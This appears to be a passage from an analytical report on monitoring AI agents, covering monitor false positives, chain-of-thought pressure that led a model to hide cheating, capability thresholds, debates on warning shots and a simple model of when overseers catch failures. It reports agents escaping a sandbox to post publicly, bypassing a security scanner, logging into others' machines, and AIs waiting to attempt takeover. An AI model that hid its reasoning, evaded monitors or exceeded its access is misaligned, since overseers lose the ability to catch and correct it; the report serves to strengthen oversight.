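Long runs add to the problem when a monitor checks each action separately. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, a harmless run as long as Mythos 5's, with nearly 1,900 actions, will have about 19 false flags. The transcript monitor flagged 1% of Mythos 5's actions, which a reviewer might reasonably take for noise. This may be why Anthropic says the monitor would probably have missed the incident.

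People can also dismiss correct flags. When Anthropic's monitors flagged flawed training tasks earlier in 2026, human reviewers wrote some of them off as false positives, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Real flaws were not rare, since Anthropic flagged over 10% of its training environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating during a month-long freeze on changes that began in April. Reviewers who saw one real case in a million would presumably be even more likely to dismiss a flag.

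### What written reasoning leaves out

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning depends on the agent writing down what it is doing, and training can change whether it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that penalized what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's use of words related to cheating fell by 61% during training, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

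If the signs of cheating are proportional to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement even though the cheating got worse.

In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned its cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This makes it more likely that the penalty caused the change.

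The finding matters for the replays because the transcript monitor caught the research model only through what it wrote. If training had taught the model to leave out remarks about harm, the monitor would probably have had nothing to flag. The monitor failed differently with Mythos 5, which wrote a great deal about its situation, and the monitor accepted its account. Removing the reasoning helped with Mythos 5 but would not help with an agent whose actions look ordinary. Google's run was small, though, and concerned shortcuts on training tasks, so it can't show how often an agent in trouble would fail to mention a forbidden plan.

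Developers can apply this kind of pressure without meaning to. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an essay published by Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic did this to Claude Mythos Preview in around 8% of training episodes, and that it was at least the second such accident. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for written reasoning.) Mythos Preview was not involved in the incidents, so this doesn't by itself explain what Mythos 5 wrote. Redwood notes that Anthropic's own risk report does not rely much on monitoring written reasoning. Redwood also credits OpenAI with apparently keeping such pressure off its models' reasoning, and says that those models seem quite willing to write down that they intend to misbehave.

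There is still a good case for reading a model's reasoning. In *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier paper from OpenAI, a monitor that read the reasoning of the model o3-mini could be far more effective at catching cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions and outputs. The monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the model it was checking. The model in Google's run was still mentioning nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

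## Monitoring systems just below a capability threshold

How closely a company needs to monitor a model depends partly on how much damage the model could do. AI companies' safety policies therefore set capability thresholds, levels of ability above which a system could cause a specified serious harm. A model just below a threshold would usually fail if it attempted the harm, but might occasionally succeed. People hope to learn from failed attempts before a more capable model arrives, but they can do so only if they recognize those attempts.

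### Where companies draw the line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI explains that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could create unprecedented ones.

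OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI repeated this definition in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), when it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, which is below Critical, yet copies of Sol took part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

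Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The threshold applies only if these systems are also good enough at acting alone and at subterfuge that they could plausibly commit sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic recommends that developers of such systems make a strong argument that this sabotage won't happen. At first the argument may "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, developers will probably need other support, such as monitoring and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive.

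A system can fall short of these definitions and still succeed occasionally. An agent that broke into well-defended systems in 5% of attempts would probably not count as Critical, but it would have a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. An agent with poor alternatives might well try, since its break-even chance of success can be below 5%.

It is also hard to measure how far a model is from a threshold. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from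 Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Overseers who think a system is just below a threshold should therefore allow that it may be above it.

### Whether weaker systems will fail visibly

A warning shot is a failed or limited harmful act that alerts people before a worse one. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?*, a forum post, argues that we should expect warning shots. Its example is an AI with about 70% to 120% of human ability and a goal best served by destroying humanity. The AI would probably fail, but it might try anyway because it expected to be replaced. The post suggests that developers could make its successors less likely to share its goal by slightly changing each model's structure and random starting point. People would then see destructive attempts fail, perhaps including one that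 killed 100,000 people, before any attempt succeeded. But they might get no warning if AI went very quickly from a quarter of human ability to three times human ability.

Carlsmith also considers warning shots plausible. Weaker systems are worse at predicting when people will catch them, so they are more likely to misbehave where people can correct them. He would prefer such failures to come early, when the systems are easier to control and there is more time to study what went wrong.

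Others expect few warnings. In one forum debate, a participant argued that only a very narrow range separates an AI too stupid to do frightening damage from one too smart to fail at a takeover, and that systems within that range would probably realize they were in it and wait. The participant gave about a 5% chance to the most plausible exception, in which an AI with little to gain from waiting attempts a takeover with a 1% chance of success and gets part of the way. Someone else replied that the range looks narrow only if the AI has to take over a country, and that it is much wider for killing many people or stealing a company's money, as human criminals demonstrate.

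The argument that AIs will wait doesn't depend on a narrow range. Seizing power, deceiving people, and judging whether an attempt would work are separate abilities. If deception and judgment develop first, AIs will hold back until they are likely to win, even if all their abilities improve gradually. Sailors planning a mutiny keep quiet until they have enough support, so a captain may never see a failed mutiny before a successful one. The overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues measured is some evidence against deception and judgment developing first.

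An opponent in that debate accepted the mutiny example but expected other warnings. Assuming that progress is gradual and that the problem is still unsolved when AIs become able to do each kind of damage, this person estimated a 90% chance of deception comparable to a crime such as embezzlement, a 60% chance of a disaster that would be huge news, and a 20% chance of a failed takeover. People who disagree about whether there will be warning shots may therefore expect much the same events, but disagree about whether a case of embezzlement would make anyone more careful about a takeover.

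The incidents of 2026 were smaller warnings. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, concludes that the agents seemed to be trying to complete their tasks, or appear to, rather than pursue any broader goal. The incidents show that agents can fail visibly and harm outsiders well before a takeover is possible, but they provide much less evidence about how an AI would behave if it wanted power and had a reason to wait.

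Carlsmith doubts that even frequent warnings would be enough. As systems get better at predicting what people will detect, warnings may become rarer whether or not the systems are any safer, and people may conclude that the problem is fixed. An AI may also learn what it could gain from power at about the same time as it learns to avoid detection, which would leave little time for clumsy attempts. Developers who recognize a problem may only patch it. If they penalize a model for lying, for example, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. Some developers may continue because they think the risk is small or the profit justifies it. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, which remains unsolved even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

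### What people can learn from a failure

Failures of weaker systems may not teach people much about stronger ones. A participant in another online debate used an example to explain why secretly disloyal AIs are hard to study. Suppose AIs above some level of ability, X, can reliably hide their intentions, and a takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can then catch disloyal AIs only below X, but safety methods have to keep working all the way to Y. The AIs just below X are the most useful to study because they are most like the dangerous ones, but researchers will miss many of them. If a new training method makes the signs of disloyalty disappear, researchers can't easily tell whether the AI has become loyal or better at hiding its disloyalty.

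The other participant in that debate expects a long series of models with gradually growing abilities and responsibilities, so any tendency to pursue hidden goals should show up in small ways well before models are powerful enough to take over. A model would avoid showing such signs only if it cared about nothing except a takeover and was content to leave that to a successor several generations later. The participant granted that scheming and collusion between AIs are among the harder things to study, and that researchers might find the problem getting worse.

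If the first participant is right, a company that watches for failures just below a threshold near Y is watching at the wrong capability level. A disloyal system at that level would already be well above X and would produce no visible failures, so the absence of failures would be weak evidence of safety.

People may also draw the wrong lesson from a failure they do see. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligent AI would not make clumsy mistakes, so any clear disaster will almost certainly come from a much weaker system. People can then blame the disaster on that system's weakness. If a terrorist tricked an AI into helping to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick, and use the disaster as a reason to build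 one.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI developers unfavorably with NASA. After the fatal Apollo 1 fire, NASA identified the probable causes, including worn wiring near a leaky cooling line, and built a better spacecraft. AI developers can't trace a model's behavior to its causes in this way, so they retrain the model until the behavior becomes rare.

In August 2025, the supplement described humanity's response to earlier warning signs as more or less a collective shrug, but the response to the incidents of 2026 was stronger. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Some researchers and industry leaders also came to favor slowing AI development soon. But people disagreed about what had happened. IST complained in August that analyses either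 were very alarmist or greatly played down the incidents. Cotra adds that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control, so it is hard to know whether the companies' changes address the right problem.

### How often a recognized failure comes first

Whether people get a warning depends on how often attempts fail and how often overseers recognize the failures. A simple model can illustrate how these combine, though its inputs are invented and it is not a published result.

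Suppose an AI keeps attempting some harm. Each attempt succeeds with chance *p*, and overseers recognize each failure with chance *r*. Let *Q* be the chance that a recognized failure comes before the first success. The first attempt is a recognized failure with chance (1 − *p*)*r*. With chance (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) it fails without anyone recognizing it, and the AI is back where it started. So

*Q* = (1 − *p*)*r* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*Q*

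Solving for *Q* gives

*Q* = (1 − *p*)*r* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*)

| Chance of success, *p* | Chance of recognizing a failure, *r* | Chance that a recognized failure comes first, *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 85% |
| 5% | 2% | 28% |
| 50% | 30% | 23% |
| 90% | 30% | 3% |

An AI whose plans have a 5% chance of success fails on average 19 times for every success, so overseers can miss most of its failures and still probably recognize one in time. At a 50% chance, it fails only once for every success. If an AI waits until it has a 90% chance, even overseers who recognize every failure will see one before a success only 10% of the time. Overseers' chance of getting a warning therefore depends heavily on whether AIs will know when to wait.

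In the model, desperate plans give less warning than confident ones only if they are sufficiently harder to recognize. Suppose desperate plans succeed 5% of the time, confident plans succeed 50% of the time, and overseers recognize 30% of failed confident plans. Desperate plans would then give less warning only if overseers recognized fewer than about 1.6% of failed desperate plans. If overseers recognized 10% of them, they would still have a 66% chance of a warning from the desperate plans, compared with 23% from the confident ones.

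These results assume that attempts are independent, that *p* and *r* stay constant, and that the AI keeps trying after every unrecognized failure. Independence is probably the least realistic assumption, because overseers who accept an innocent explanation once are likely to accept it again. In the extreme case, there is a 30% chance that they recognize every failure of a certain kind and a 70% chance that they recognize none. They still recognize 30% of failures on average, but with *p* at 5%, *Q* falls from 85% to about 29%.

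The chance of success may also rise as the AI learns or as stronger models replace it. If it starts at 5% and doubles with each attempt until success is certain, *Q* falls from 85% to 61%. A recognized failure also helps only if people respond well. If the chance of success stays at 5% and overseers recognize 30% of failures, but only one in five of those leads to an effective remedy, the chance that a remedy comes before a success is 53%.

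### Models that keep trying

Suppose again that each attempt has a 5% chance of success and that overseers recognize 30% of failures as warnings. An AI that stops after one attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 28.5% chance of giving a recognized warning. The rest of the time, it fails and nobody learns anything. An AI that never stops has about a 15% chance of succeeding before it gives a recognized warning and an 85% chance of giving the warning first. Both chances are about three times as high as with a single attempt.

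OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a change of this kind between generations of models. OpenAI had an internal model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model was supposed to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions called for submitting them on GitHub, a public site. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked access to GitHub. The new one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and posted its results publicly.

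The earlier models apparently stopped and returned to the user at least partly because they lacked persistence or skill, but someone who had tested only those models could have thought they were respecting the barrier. OpenAI says they were less persistent and also failed to find vulnerabilities, so we can't tell from this example how much each contributed. The example is also a single anecdote about a fairly harmless act, and OpenAI gives no figures for how often models of either generation gave up.

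In another case, a security scanner blocked the same internal model as it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model got around the scanner and told the user it was doing so. Its goal was easy to infer, but safeguards that checked one action at a time could still miss the plan, because each step could look acceptable. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught such behavior, and the company suspended access to the model. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped them stay within bounds.

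Such changes matter because developers' arguments for safety still depend heavily on what their models can't do. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models was low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The review was fairly brief and based on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions.

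Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. The argument that a model is incapable gets weaker as the model approaches a threshold, and a failed attempt also becomes more likely to cause serious damage, so developers need other safeguards working before then.

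### Practical measures and their costs

Developers can make desperate plans less common by checking that tasks are solvable before giving them to agents. This takes little work when a task comes with a working solution, but much more for the hardest tests. At one working day per task, checking all 898 tasks in ExploitGym would take one person about four years. Discarding every task without a known solution would make it harder to tell how close a model is to a threshold. METR said it would need more hard tasks to establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities by testing alone, and tasks that no model has solved are usually the hardest to check. A reasonable compromise is to keep unverified tasks, label them, and run them under stricter isolation.

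Agents also need a way to stop. This is easy to provide, and it worked well in Anthropic's replays when agents had it early enough. However, agents will sometimes quit tasks they could have finished, which means lost work for ordinary users. In a capability test, quitting may make a model look weaker than it is, and a model could quit on purpose to appear harmless. Evaluators can require a reason for quitting and have someone continue a sample of the abandoned tasks, though this takes some extra computing and staff time.

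Reviewers would probably understand an agent's next step better if they knew which of its routes were blocked. A monitor could list failed passwords, missing files and unreachable machines beside each action it flags. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model noticed that it had lost a resource it had been using and began logging into other machines, including some belonging to other employees that it had no good reason to try. A reviewer who saw only the logins might take them for routine maintenance. Knowing about the missing resource would give the reviewer a reason to ask what the model was looking for.

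This requires monitors to follow a whole run. OpenAI built such a monitor after its model's misbehavior and replayed a small set of cases with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The first version was deliberately conservative and interrupted users unnecessarily, so OpenAI has continued to adjust it. Monitoring also uses a lot of computing power. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a later, broader system uses roughly 20% as much as running the monitored models.

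Telling reviewers about blocked routes could backfire. A reviewer who is no longer surprised may not look closely, or may excuse the agent because it had no other way to finish. The list should therefore state what the agent may do as well as what it can't do. It should also be kept from the agent, which would otherwise learn which defenses work. Nobody has tested whether such a list improves recognition, but the experiment on overseers described earlier could easily include that test.

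The most demanding measure is to investigate odd behavior even when it has an innocent explanation. OpenAI now requires something close to this for the most serious alerts. Its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If such a rule had applied in June and the system had classed the alert as serious enough, OpenAI's on-call staff could not have let the hacking run continue merely because the agents' behavior seemed harmless.

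Staff time limits how widely a company can apply this rule, because real cases are so rare that nearly all alerts about odd behavior will be false. If one person from each of the three teams spent half an hour on each of 20 false alerts a day, the reviews would take 30 hours of staff time daily. Pauses can be a much greater burden. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its defenses and monitoring, and in mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

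In the simple model, careful investigation helps most while a system's attempts still usually fail. When each attempt has a 5% chance of success, raising overseers' chance of recognizing a failure from 2% to 10% raises their chance of getting a warning before a success from 28% to 66%. When each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the same improvement raises it only from 2% to 9%. Companies could start with oddities that recur across runs and give some of them to reviewers who haven't heard the accepted explanation, so that one person's mistake doesn't decide every case.
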